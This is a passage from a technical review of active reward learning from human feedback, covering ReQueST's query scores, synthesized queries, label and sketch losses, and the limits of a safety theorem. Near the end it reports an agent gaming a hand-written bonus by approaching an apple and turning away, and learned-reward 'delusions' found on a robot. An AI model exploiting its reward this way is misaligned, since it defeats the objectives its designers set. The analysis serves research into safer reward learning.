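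Volume removal can favour uninformative questions. Suppose a person's choices follow the formula used by Christiano and colleagues, in which two clips with equal reward are equally likely to win. If the two clips in a question are identical, each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are. Either answer then removes half of the total, the most any question can guarantee, even though it gives no information about the weights. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library of these methods, reports that volume removal often produces pairs of very similar trajectories in practice. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that such questions are hard to answer as well as uninformative.

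That paper proposes information gain instead, which is also called mutual information:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the weights w were known, which reflects how unsure the person would be. A good question is therefore one whose answer the model can't yet predict but the person can give with confidence. For two identical clips, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), information gain gives consistently better results than volume removal. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods choose one question, or one batch, at a time.

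If the four networks represent the range of plausible reward functions, ReQueST's disagreement score, their average KL divergence from the mean prediction, is exactly the information gain (or mutual information) from labelling one transition. In the worked example, the mean prediction has entropy 0.693 and the four separate predictions have average entropy 0.325, so the information gain is 0.368, the same as the disagreement score. Reddy and colleagues say that they did not compare their score with mutual information. The two would have matched for single labels, but they can differ for whole trajectories, where neighbouring steps reveal some of the same information.

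In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead asked the user to choose between reward functions by looking at what each one would make the agent do. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She penalises high prices and then layovers, and stops once the assistant picks the right flight. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because none in training was cheap enough for the assistant to choose. Their method asks her to choose between a reward function that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice reveals how much she dislikes flying at night.

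Questions about inferior options gave better results than learning only from the reward function Alice would design herself. Choosing questions by information gain also clearly outperformed choosing them at random, though a program again simulated Alice's answers. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can learn nothing about a feature that is absent from the training environment, a limit that matters for safety. ReQueST can ask about states that the agent would never reach in training, provided that its simulator can generate them.

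Unlike these methods, ReQueST does not track exactly which reward functions are still plausible, but it can train neural networks on images without anyone listing the features in advance. It also has two scores that do not measure uncertainty, one for the highest predicted reward and one for the lowest.

### Asking only what the agent needs to know

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) returns to the principle behind the value of information, that a label matters only if it changes what the agent does. In its example, a robot collects food and has time for only a few moves. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four.

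Their algorithm keeps a set of policies that could each be optimal, given the answers so far. Writing G(π) for the total reward that policy π is expected to collect, it chooses a question in two steps:

1. Find the two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The algorithm could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret (lower is better) of the resulting policy for two robot bodies.

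| Way of choosing questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the whole corridor, including parts the robot had not yet learned to reach. Lindner and colleagues' method began with clips near the start and moved forward as the policy improved. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere. It was only slightly ahead in a simple driving task, and on a set of eight standard robot tasks it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few. With neural networks, it took about 80 hours to run, compared with 20 for the alternatives.

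The two methods suit different situations. Lindner and colleagues assume that the agent can easily interact with its environment and will be deployed there, and they warn that their approach may not be the best way to learn a reward model that transfers elsewhere. On the square map, where training starts next to the goal, their algorithm might stop asking once it was clear that the goal was the best place to go, before it had located the trap. That would do no harm in training but could be disastrous when the agent starts next to the trap. ReQueST uses labels on places the training agent would never visit, which is wasteful if deployment resembles training. In that case it did no better than methods that ask about real trajectories.

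### Work since 2025

Much of the recent work tries to make these scores practical for large neural networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes disagreement within an ensemble as the most common score for neural reward models and information gain as the best one for small, simple models. Information gain is hard to use with neural networks because it needs many plausible versions of the reward model. An ensemble provides them by training several networks, each retrained on all the data after every answer. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in a small number of directions in which the network's weights can vary, and update this estimate using only the latest answer. On standard robot benchmarks, their method needed as many answers as the alternatives or fewer, and ran much faster. The method chooses questions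 from a fixed pool of recorded trajectories, so on its own it can't ask about a danger that no recording contains.

A better estimate of uncertainty doesn't guarantee better questions. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which used a simulated person and robot, reducing the error in predicting preferences to 10% took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by mutual information, and 413 with another rule, Boundary Lookahead. But the advantage of mutual information shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more answers than random questions did. Choosing questions by uncertainty alone may therefore work poorly when the states are images, which have many dimensions.

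The same problem arises for language models, where developers pay people to compare pairs of responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of comparisons needed, and this guarantee depends on how difficult the problem is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully studied the approximations behind such methods for reward models built from deep networks.

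Another approach is to tell people which aspect of the behaviour a question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which a person has taught a robot arm some aspects of a task well and neglected others. Someone showing the arm how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The method discards what the demonstrations imply about the neglected aspects, so that choosing questions by information gain favours those aspects. It also tells the person which aspect to look at when comparing the two options.

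In simulation, discarding the misleading information improved the learned reward by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 participants, the better-aimed questions and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although some participants disliked judging one aspect in isolation.

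Merker and colleagues showed participants every trajectory in simulation, because running arbitrary trajectories on a real robot is unsafe. They considered filtering out the dangerous ones and running the rest on a real arm, but participants would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained on such data gives too much reward to behaviour people would reject.

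## Keeping synthesized behaviour realistic enough to judge

A search for the highest-scoring trajectory can produce images unlike anything in the recordings. A person can't give such a clip a meaningful label. ReQueST therefore adds a penalty for unrealistic trajectories to each of its four scores. Some of the first attempts to let a learning program make up its own questions had the same problem.

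### Questions that people could not answer

In membership query synthesis, a learning program requests labels for examples it creates rather than for examples picked from a collection. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, lists it among the first forms of active learning studied. In 1990 Baum and Lang tested it on artificial problems, where a second neural network supplied the correct labels. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, expected that a human expert could supply them for most practical problems.

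When the two researchers tried this with handwritten characters and human labellers, many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. The earlier tests could not have revealed this problem, because a network outputs an answer for any input, recognisable or not.

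An image can be hard to label because it looks like no real character, or because it clearly shows a borderline case. More realism helps only with the unrecognisable images. A neatly drawn character halfway between a 5 and a 7 is still ambiguous, and Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people are usually inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends. ReQueST's digit queries show both problems, since the disagreement queries look coherent but ambiguous and the novelty queries look grainy.

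Angluin and colleagues proposed letting people answer "I don't know". They proved that if a program can efficiently learn a class of concepts despite some wrong answers, it can also do so despite the same amount of missing answers. In their setting, "I don't know" is therefore at least as good as a guess. Whether the reverse holds was an open question. They also argued that if a person can't classify a blurry image, it doesn't matter how the trained program classifies it. That is reasonable for recognizing digits but not for avoiding danger, because an agent may still have to decide whether to enter a state that people found hard to judge.

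Most of the field responded by choosing queries from real examples, which are at least recognisable. Settles mentions one promising exception, a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast experiments. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for random experiments, and no one had to interpret its queries, because the label was whether the yeast grew. But real examples can't cover a danger that nobody has recorded, so ReQueST returns to synthesized queries and is designed to keep them recognisable.

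### The synthesis objective

ReQueST produces each query by solving

maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ) over z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, z_T.

J is one of the four scores, p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory under the learned simulator, and z₀ to z_T are the codes of its states. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of realism against the score. The logarithm turns the product in the likelihood into a sum:

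log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + a constant.

The search uses gradient ascent. It starts from a series of codes and actions, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the objective, moves every number slightly in the direction that increases the objective, and repeats. This is like training a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the trajectory changes. When the search ends, the decoder turns the codes into images for the user. For simulators that don't allow gradients to be calculated, Reddy and colleagues suggest a gradient-free search method.

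Searching over codes takes much less computation than searching over pixels, since a 51-frame Car Racing query has 626,688 pixel values but only 1,632 code values. The results are also more realistic, because the decoder learned to produce images like those in the recordings. Even with λ = 0, the search can't produce arbitrary pixel noise.

In the square map, placing the next position k standard deviations from where the hand-written dynamics predict it lowers the search's objective by λk²/2 when the penalty is switched on. The search will therefore accept a gap of up to √(2/λ) standard deviations to gain one extra unit of predicted reward. That gap is about 14 standard deviations when λ = 0.01, 4.5 when λ = 0.1 and 1.4 when λ = 1. The agent can appear almost anywhere when λ is small, but has to move more like a real agent as λ increases.

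The effect also depends on the size of the score. In the search for low reward, jumping into the trap can gain ten units, which at λ = 0.1 is enough to offset a gap of about 14 standard deviations. Reddy and colleagues note that the best λ may depend on the scale of the score, although they found that one value generally worked for all four scores.

### Collocation and shooting

This objective treats the states as free variables alongside the actions, an approach called collocation. Only the penalty discourages states that don't follow from the ones before them, so a collocated Car Racing clip could show the car jumping from one stretch of road to another between frames.

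In the alternative, shooting, only the starting state and the actions are free. The simulator calculates every later state from them:

zₜ₊₁ = E[zₜ₊₁ | z₀, a₀, …, aₜ],

where E is the simulator's average prediction. The search can change what the driver does but can't move the car directly, so every query is feasible under the model. In Car Racing this leaves 182 numbers to optimise, compared with 1,782 for collocation.

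Reddy and colleagues say they use λ = ∞ as a convenient label for shooting. If λ were actually infinite, the search would ignore the score wherever likelihoods differed, and would favour the most predictable driving over the most useful.

A trajectory that is feasible under the model may be impossible in the real environment, because the model makes mistakes. Shooting also uses the average prediction, whereas the simulator normally draws a sample. When several futures are possible, the clip may therefore show none of them.

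### The experiment with λ

Reddy and colleagues compared different values of λ in their three tests, with three random seeds for each.

| Test | Best setting | Setting in the main experiments | Change between training and the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | An intermediate value | 0.1 for disagreement, 0.01 for novelty | Digits 5 to 9, then 0 to 4 |
| Square map | 0 (they tried only 0 and ∞) | 0 | Start next to the goal, then next to the trap |
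| Car Racing | ∞ | ∞ | None |

They explain the pattern using the last column. In the first two tests, the agent will face states it rarely saw in training, so it helps to ask the user about unusual ones. In Car Racing, the training and test environments are the same and strange clips are hard for a user to interpret, so realism matters more.

The result on the map follows largely from the setup of the test, which the researchers describe as a sanity check that λ = 0 should pass and λ = ∞ should fail. With single-move queries, shooting can only produce queries about points right beside the start, because the agent can move at most 0.01 on a map one unit wide. Longer queries would have removed this limit, since the opposite corner is about 141 moves away and an agent's run can last 1,000. The test shows that queries must be able to reach distant states, which they can do without breaking the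 laws of motion.

The digit test probably underestimates the harm that unrealistic images do. Its simulated user was a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar labelled images. Like the network that answered in 1990, it always returns an answer, even for a blur that would have confused a person.

A program also labelled the Car Racing clips, so the advantage of λ = ∞ in that test doesn't measure how much strange clips would confuse people. The advantage may come from what the clips show. With λ = 0, most of them show the same kinds of behaviour as with λ = ∞, but less realistic and more extreme. Only the novelty query's clips show different behaviour. In these, the car stands still with λ = ∞, while with λ = 0 it heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map, and labels of the void are of little use to an agent that has to drive around a track.

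### Repairs for Car Racing

Collocation didn't work in Car Racing even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues found the queries incomprehensible and changed the method in two ways.

They stopped optimising the starting state and used a real frame from the recordings instead, so every clip begins with a picture that makes sense. The queries can then only cover what the car can reach from a recorded position within 50 steps. In Car Racing that is enough to drive off the road, but it would not allow queries about places far from anything in the recordings, which were the most useful kind on the map.

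They also stopped the search from choosing the next code freely. The search now chooses its own weights m for the simulator's five bell curves, and the next code is the average that these weights give. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the chosen weights and the weights w that the simulator predicted:

H(m, w) = −Σ mᵢ ln wᵢ.

Suppose there were only two curves, with predicted weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Putting all the weight on the likely curve adds a penalty of 0.11, and putting it all on the unlikely one adds a penalty of 2.3. The search can therefore steer towards an unlikely future for a moderate penalty, but it can't produce a future that none of the curves represents. Reddy and colleagues report that this made the trajectories easier to optimise and understand.

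The main Car Racing experiments used shooting, which leaves the simulator's predictions unchanged. The second repair therefore matters only for the settings with a finite λ, which did worse in the comparison.

### A simpler scheme for the 3D arena

Rahtz and colleagues left out the realism penalty. Each of their clips starts from a real frame in the held-back recordings, and only the actions can vary, so this is shooting with a fixed start. They collected judgements in two rounds:

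1. The simulator generated 500 clips from random sequences of actions, and a contractor's judgements of these trained a first reward model.
2. The researchers generated 200 more clips by optimising the actions, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest.

The first round has to be random because there is no reward model to optimise yet. But random clips provide little information about the task, since only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple.

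In the second round, the algorithm calculates how the predicted reward depends on each predicted image, how each image depends on the simulator's hidden state, and how that state depends on the actions. It combines these to find which changes to the actions would raise or lower the reward. This works best if the reward changes gradually. The contractors drew reward sketches, curves that rise as the agent approaches an apple, so a small turn towards the apple earns slightly more reward. Rahtz and colleagues suspect the search would be harder if only eating the apple earned reward, because most small changes to the actions would then leave the reward unchanged. They could not check this because the reward models they trained on such sparse labels were too poor.

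Shooting kept the clips consistent with the simulator, but the simulator sometimes produced blurred or distorted scenes. The contractors had instructions to draw a reward of 0 both when no apple was in view and when a video was too blurry to interpret. The reward model therefore received the same label for both cases, and could learn that a blurred view of a cliff edge is harmless. Leaving the unclear frames out of the training data would avoid this, and would amount to the "I don't know" answer that Angluin and colleagues proposed.

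### Later work with generated queries

Several researchers have since returned to synthesizing queries, each keeping them close to real data. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) makes its queries by editing a small set of real labelled texts, which resembles starting a clip from a real frame.

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, used a variational autoencoder, the same kind of network that compresses the Car Racing images, to turn film-review sentences into codes of 50 numbers. Their algorithm chose codes near the boundary between positive and negative reviews, and the decoder turned these into new sentences. They limited the search to codes within √50, or about 7, of the centre of the code space, instead of using a penalty. This is the typical distance from the centre for codes drawn from the distribution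 that the autoencoder assumes.

The first author alone labelled the results, without knowing which method had produced each sentence. He skipped 21% to 28% of the generated sentences as neutral or uninterpretable, compared with 34% to 39% of the real ones. He took a median of 1.4 or 1.9 seconds to label a generated sentence, depending on the variant, and just over 4 seconds to label a real one, partly because the generated sentences had about half as many words. Picking the real sentences closest to the chosen codes gave the best results for the same number of labels, but the generated sentences were clearly better for the same labelling time.

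The study shows that people can judge synthesized text, at least when it is short. Schumann and Rehbein say that images from generative adversarial networks remained hard to interpret when researchers used them as queries. Reddy and colleagues name one of the papers that Schumann and Rehbein cite for this as an inspiration for ReQueST.

For robots, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes its queries from the planner, which tries many action sequences in a learned dynamics model, keeps the best, generates similar ones and repeats. Every trajectory the planner considers is feasible under the model, as in shooting, and requires no further interaction with the environment. The method draws pairs from all the rounds, because trajectories from the last round alone can be so similar that people's preferences between them are unreliable. *Active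 Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also generates new pairs with the controller it is training. In numerical tests, this could outperform choosing pairs at random and came closer to the results obtained with a larger set of human answers.

*CRED* (2026) generates the environment as well as the behaviour, rather than starting from a recorded frame. For each candidate environment, it samples several plausible reward functions and generates a trajectory for each. Each trajectory suits some plausible set of preferences, so the behaviour should at least look purposeful. However, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

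Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, offer another way to trade realism against a score. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) analyses models that generate samples to match a requested reward. A more ambitious request acts somewhat like a smaller λ, moving the samples further from the training data. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a request slightly above the average reward in the labelled data yields samples at least as good as that average. The method doesn't ask people to judge the samples.

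None of these methods solves the problem of borderline cases, where a clip is realistic but people still can't agree on the label. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for comparisons. Its model of how people answer includes how confident they are likely to be, and its algorithm, Info-Synth, creates pairs that people should be able to judge reliably. ReQueST's disagreement score doesn't include people's likely confidence.

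## Turning human judgements into a reward model

Once a person can tell what a clip shows, their judgement has to be turned into numbers that a neural network can learn from. Researchers have asked people to label each step, draw a curve of how well the agent is doing over time, or say which of two clips is better. Each kind of answer needs its own loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and leaves the designer some constants to choose. These constants help determine how much danger the agent will accept to do the task.

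### Good, unsafe or neutral

Reddy and colleagues used the simplest kind of answer, in which the user labels each transition good, unsafe or neutral, and the system stores the transition with its label. In Car Racing, good means reaching a new patch of road. Kazantzidis and colleagues rebuilt this scheme with a real person answering. The user could skip any clip too garbled to judge, and a label took 1.66 seconds on average.

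Each network in the ensemble is a classifier, and its training minimises the cross-entropy

loss = −Σ ln p(c),

where c is the label the user gave and p(c) is the probability the network assigned to it. A transition adds 0.01 to the loss if the network gave the user's label a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gave that label a probability of 0.01.

The labels give each transition's class but not the size of its reward, so the designer sets a fixed reward for each class. The model weights these rewards by the ensemble's class probabilities. On the square map, a good transition is worth 1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. In Car Racing, the respective values are 10, −1 and 0.

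Suppose a move has probability p of being unsafe and is otherwise good. On the map, its predicted reward is

(1 − p) − 10p,

which is better than a neutral move only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. In Car Racing the predicted reward is

10(1 − p) − p,

which stays positive until p reaches 10/11, or about 91%. The same classifier, trained on the same labels, would therefore produce a timid agent with the first set of constants and a reckless one with the second.

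The Car Racing values match the rewards that the researchers used to score the game. With these values, crossing five steps of grass is worthwhile if it gains even one extra patch of road. That is reasonable in a racing game but would be unacceptable beside a cliff. Users can label any number of steps unsafe, but they cannot say how unsafe those steps are, so the designer decides how much the danger matters.

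### Reward sketches

In reward sketching, an annotator moves the mouse across a recorded video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot seems to finishing the task at each moment. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced the technique in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* for a robot arm that lifts and stacks objects. It suits tasks in which people can reliably say which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues note that it would work poorly for walking, because the motion repeats, and for tasks where speed matters.

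Their annotators agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but often not about the overall scale. The researchers therefore did not train the network to reproduce the drawn values. Whenever a sketch put frame q more than 0.2 above frame t from the same episode, they used the loss

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1),

where r is the predicted reward. This is zero once the prediction for q exceeds the prediction for t by at least 0.1. If one annotator draws 0.3 and 0.6 for the two frames and another draws 0.5 and 0.9, both sketches have the same effect. A second loss term separates successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

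Rahtz and colleagues trained the network on the drawn values by minimising the squared difference between prediction and sketch. They tried to standardise the scale by instructing contractors to draw 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, and 10 only when almost touching it. For danger, contractors could draw −10 but nothing between −10 and 0. The researchers later shrank the scale, which ran from −10 to 10, to −1 to 1.

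The reward model takes one image and outputs one number. It has 2.2 million parameters and trains in about an hour on one graphics processor, far less than the simulator needed.

Most frames show nothing of interest, so a network can reach a low average error without learning to recognise the frames that matter. If one frame in fifty shows an apple close up, worth 0.9, and the rest are worth 0, a network that outputs 0 for every image has an average squared error of only 0.02 × 0.81, or about 0.016. Rahtz and colleagues therefore filled each training batch with 40% frames close to an apple, 30% close to a hazard and 30% close to neither. In such a batch, the apple frames alone add 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.32, to the same network's average error, so always outputting 0 no longer gives a low error.

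### The hand-written bonus

Because the sketches reward closeness to an apple, the best policy is to walk up to one and stand there. To make the agent eat the apple, Rahtz and colleagues added a rule to the learned reward. The agent gets a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which should mean that it was next to an apple that is now gone.

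The reward was therefore only partly learned from people. The network still estimated the distance to an apple from pixels, which would be hard to program by hand. But the bonus is very large compared with the sketches. The agent plans 100 steps ahead and discounts rewards by 1% per step, so standing beside an apple for the whole plan earns at most about 63.

The penalty for danger is at most 1 per step, the same small scale as the sketches. A route that spends ten steps too close to a red block loses about 10 in reward and can still earn the bonus of 100 at the end. The contractors were told that avoiding hazards was more important than eating apples, but the bonus can reverse that priority. Rahtz and colleagues attribute the agent's contacts with the blocks to the difficulty of avoiding them in small arenas, but the size of the bonus may also have contributed.

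The agent also found a way to earn the bonus without eating. It walked up to an apple, which raised the predicted reward above 0.7, and then turned abruptly away. With no apple in view, the predicted reward dropped sharply, which triggered the bonus. The agent could then look back at the apple and earn the bonus again.

ReQueST's search for high-reward clips maximised the reward model's output without the bonus, so it could have revealed this trick only by accident. More sketches could not have fixed the rule either. Cabi and colleagues saw similar exploits, which they call delusions, in their learned rewards. They could correct these by sketching the episodes where they occurred and retraining, usually two or three times per task, but they found the exploits by running the policy on the real robot.

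Rahtz and colleagues conclude that a reward curve is awkward for a task with several stages. Either each stage needs its own curve and some way to join them, or the person must keep track of everything that has happened so far in the episode. They also conclude that their network could never have recognised an apple being eaten, because that takes at least two images, one with the apple and one without.

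### Why sparse labels failed in the 3D arena

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the good, unsafe and neutral labels in their arena, using good only for the moment an apple is eaten. They gave this version of the reward model five consecutive frames at a time so that it could detect the apple disappearing. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently, while the agent trained on sketches ate two of the three on average in the cliff-edge arena.

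They attribute this to how few of the random first-round clips showed an apple being eaten. The network had about ten positive examples in roughly 20,000 frames. A sketch of the same clips contains information about the task whenever an apple is in view, even if the agent never reaches it. Car Racing has less of this problem because a car moving along the road keeps reaching new patches.

The failure therefore has more to do with the task than with the danger. The unsafe label covered every frame near an edge or a block, and random movement probably produced many such frames. The comparison also doesn't isolate the difference between labels and sketches, since only the agent trained on sketches had the hand-written bonus for eating.

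Sketches are not much slower to collect than labels. Rahtz and colleagues put the time for a 50-frame sketch at about 90 seconds, or 1.8 seconds per frame, and Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 1.66 seconds per label. These figures come from different people and different games, so they show only that the times are of the same order. Cabi and colleagues report hundreds of frames per minute for their robot videos, where progress was presumably easier to see than in blurry simulated ones.

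### Comparing two clips

In the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, the person may also call the two clips equal or say they can't be compared. The system discards incomparable pairs. For each other pair, it stores both clips and a label μ, which is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called them equal.

The predicted probability that the first clip wins, introduced earlier in terms of the two totals R₁ and R₂, depends only on the gap between them, Δ = R₁ − R₂:

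P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.1 gives 0.75 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises

loss = −μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P),

summed over all the pairs.

People sometimes click the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. If the predicted gap is 10 and the person picks the other clip, this formula gives a loss of 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any single answer to −ln 0.05, or about 3.

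Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same amount to the reward of every step leaves the difference between two clips of equal length unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the predictions to an average of zero. The missing zero point matters for safety because a person comparing two crashes still picks one as better, and the label doesn't record that both were unacceptable. The label also doesn't record how strong the preference is, so preferring a fast stretch of driving to a slow one gives the same label of 1 as preferring a car on the road to a car in a ditch.

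### Recording whether safety was the reason

In *How to Train Your Agent*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) asked for a reason as well as a preference. Their agent moved around a small grid with deadly water at the edges. Before some moves, the system showed a person two possible actions. The person chose one and gave a warning if at least one of them was deadly. A preference with a warning became a label of 1 or 0, and a preference without one became 0.75 or 0.25.

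This version trained the policy directly instead of a reward model, replacing the exponentials in the comparison formula with the policy's probabilities for the two actions. A label of 0.75 trains the policy to make the first action three times as likely as the second, while a label of 1 pushes the probability of the second action towards zero. After a warning, the system also asked about other actions the agent could have taken. In simulation, the agent died 0.02 times on average during training, compared with 0.07 for an earlier method and at least 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

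Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to train a reward model on pairs of 20-step clips, which a person generated by driving inside the learned simulator. The user first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the label is 1 or 0 in favour of that clip. If neither is safe, the label is 0.5. The user chooses between the clips only if both are safe, and the label is then 0.75 or 0.25, or 0.5 for a tie.

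The effect of these values follows from the loss, which is lowest when P equals μ. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

For a label of 0.75 this is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training stops widening the gap between a fast clip and a slow one once it reaches that value. For a label of 1 the formula has no finite answer, so a larger gap always reduces the loss. Training changes the gap at a rate proportional to μ − P, which the table shows for four gaps.

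| Current gap | Predicted probability | Pull with label 1 | Pull with label 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

A label of 1 is also what an ordinary preference receives. The method therefore doesn't strengthen the safety judgements. It weakens all the others.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof splits the training pairs into those with at least one unsafe clip and those with two safe ones. Labels in the first group lie further from 0.5, so they produce larger gradients and have more influence on training. The proof concludes from this that the model will prioritise safety.

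The argument about pressure is correct early in training, when the predicted gaps are small. In the table, the pull at a gap of 0 is twice as strong for a safety label. But the conclusion doesn't follow, for several reasons:

- The total pressure depends on how many pairs there are of each kind. With 20 safety pairs and 480 speed pairs, the combined pull at a gap of 0 is 10 for safety and 120 for speed.
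- Two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, so the model learns to treat clipping the kerb and driving far into the grass as equally bad.
- The limit of 1.1 applies to one pair on its own. If a person ranks three safe clips from fastest to slowest and labels all three pairs, the best fit puts about 1.5 between the fastest and the slowest. With more levels of speed the total can grow further.
- The model learns that safety outweighs speed only from pairs that set a slow, safe clip against a fast, unsafe one. If the data contain few of these, nothing in the loss prevents a large reward for speed from cancelling the penalty for leaving the road.

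The theorem concerns only the reward model, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the simulator. An agent with a perfect reward model could still leave the road if the simulator predicted a bend in the wrong place.

The researchers' experiment with different weights shows that the theorem's condition is not enough. The proof requires only that the label for safety, w_s, exceed the label for other reasons, w_d, and that both exceed 0.5. The researchers trained a model for each combination of four values and measured the share of steps the car spent on grass or kerbs, averaged over ten runs.

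| w_s | w_d | Condition met? | Share of steps off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6 | Yes | 21.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | Yes | 11.7% |
| 1 | 1 (ordinary preferences) | No | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.0% |

Two settings that meet the condition were less safe than ordinary preferences, which don't meet it. The best explanation is that a safety label below 1 limits the reward gap, to 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 2.2 for a label of 0.9, so the penalty for leaving the road stays modest. When the safety label was 1, lowering the other labels improved safety but reduced the average return from 2,423 to 2,097.

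Kazantzidis and colleagues extend the scheme to several dangers by giving each its own weight and using the weight of the most serious danger that applies. Very small differences in weight matter, because a label of 0.98 limits the reward gap to ln 49, or about 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit. In their harder version of the game, they kept the weight for grass at 1 and lowered those for potholes and other cars to 0.98. The car then almost never touched the grass but hit more potholes and cars.

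### Test loss and agent performance

A common way to check a trained network is to measure its loss on examples held back from training. Rahtz and colleagues found that this loss correlated relatively poorly with the agent's performance for their reward models.

The paper gives two main reasons why a reward model with low test error may not produce a good agent. First, the test clips came from random actions and from the search for very high or very low reward, and the deployed agent doesn't necessarily visit the same states. Second, the bonus depends on exact values, which contractors could not sketch consistently, partly through carelessness but mostly because distances were hard to judge in blurry videos. For example, if the correct value close to an apple is 0.72, a model that predicts 0.69 has a squared error of 0.0009 but never triggers the bonus, while a model that predicts 0.9 triggers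 it despite an error 36 times as large.

Later work on language models found a similar gap without any hand-written bonus. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different fractions of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true human preferences and the others as imperfect proxies. They then measured how often each proxy agreed with the true model, and how much a language model lost by using the proxy instead. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 when the language model only picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it trained by reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call this a weak relationship, and policies trained on models of similar accuracy differed considerably. Under reinforcement learning, accuracy on the highest-rated responses predicted the loss better,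 probably because training moves the policy towards them. This resembles the coverage problem in the arena, since a test measures accuracy only on the kinds of behaviour it contains.

The loss was still useful for finding bad sketches. Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model, sorted the sketches by how badly it fitted them, corrected the worst and repeated this until they found no more errors. They learned most about a reward model's quality by moving around the simulator while watching a graph of its predicted reward, but they couldn't do that for dozens of candidate models. They also began to build a better test set by walking up to apples in the simulator and carefully sketching the clips themselves, but gave up because each of the six arenas would have needed its own.

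In the end they chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application, where the method is meant to avoid running agents not yet shown to be safe.

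## Planning with a learned simulator and a learned reward

ReQueST chooses actions with model-predictive control, using the trained reward model to score situations. The agent simulates several possible courses of action, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again from its new position.

### Model-predictive control in the 3D arena

The agent that Rahtz and colleagues built repeats these steps until the episode ends:

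1. The simulator's encoder turns all the real frames of the episode so far into a hidden state.
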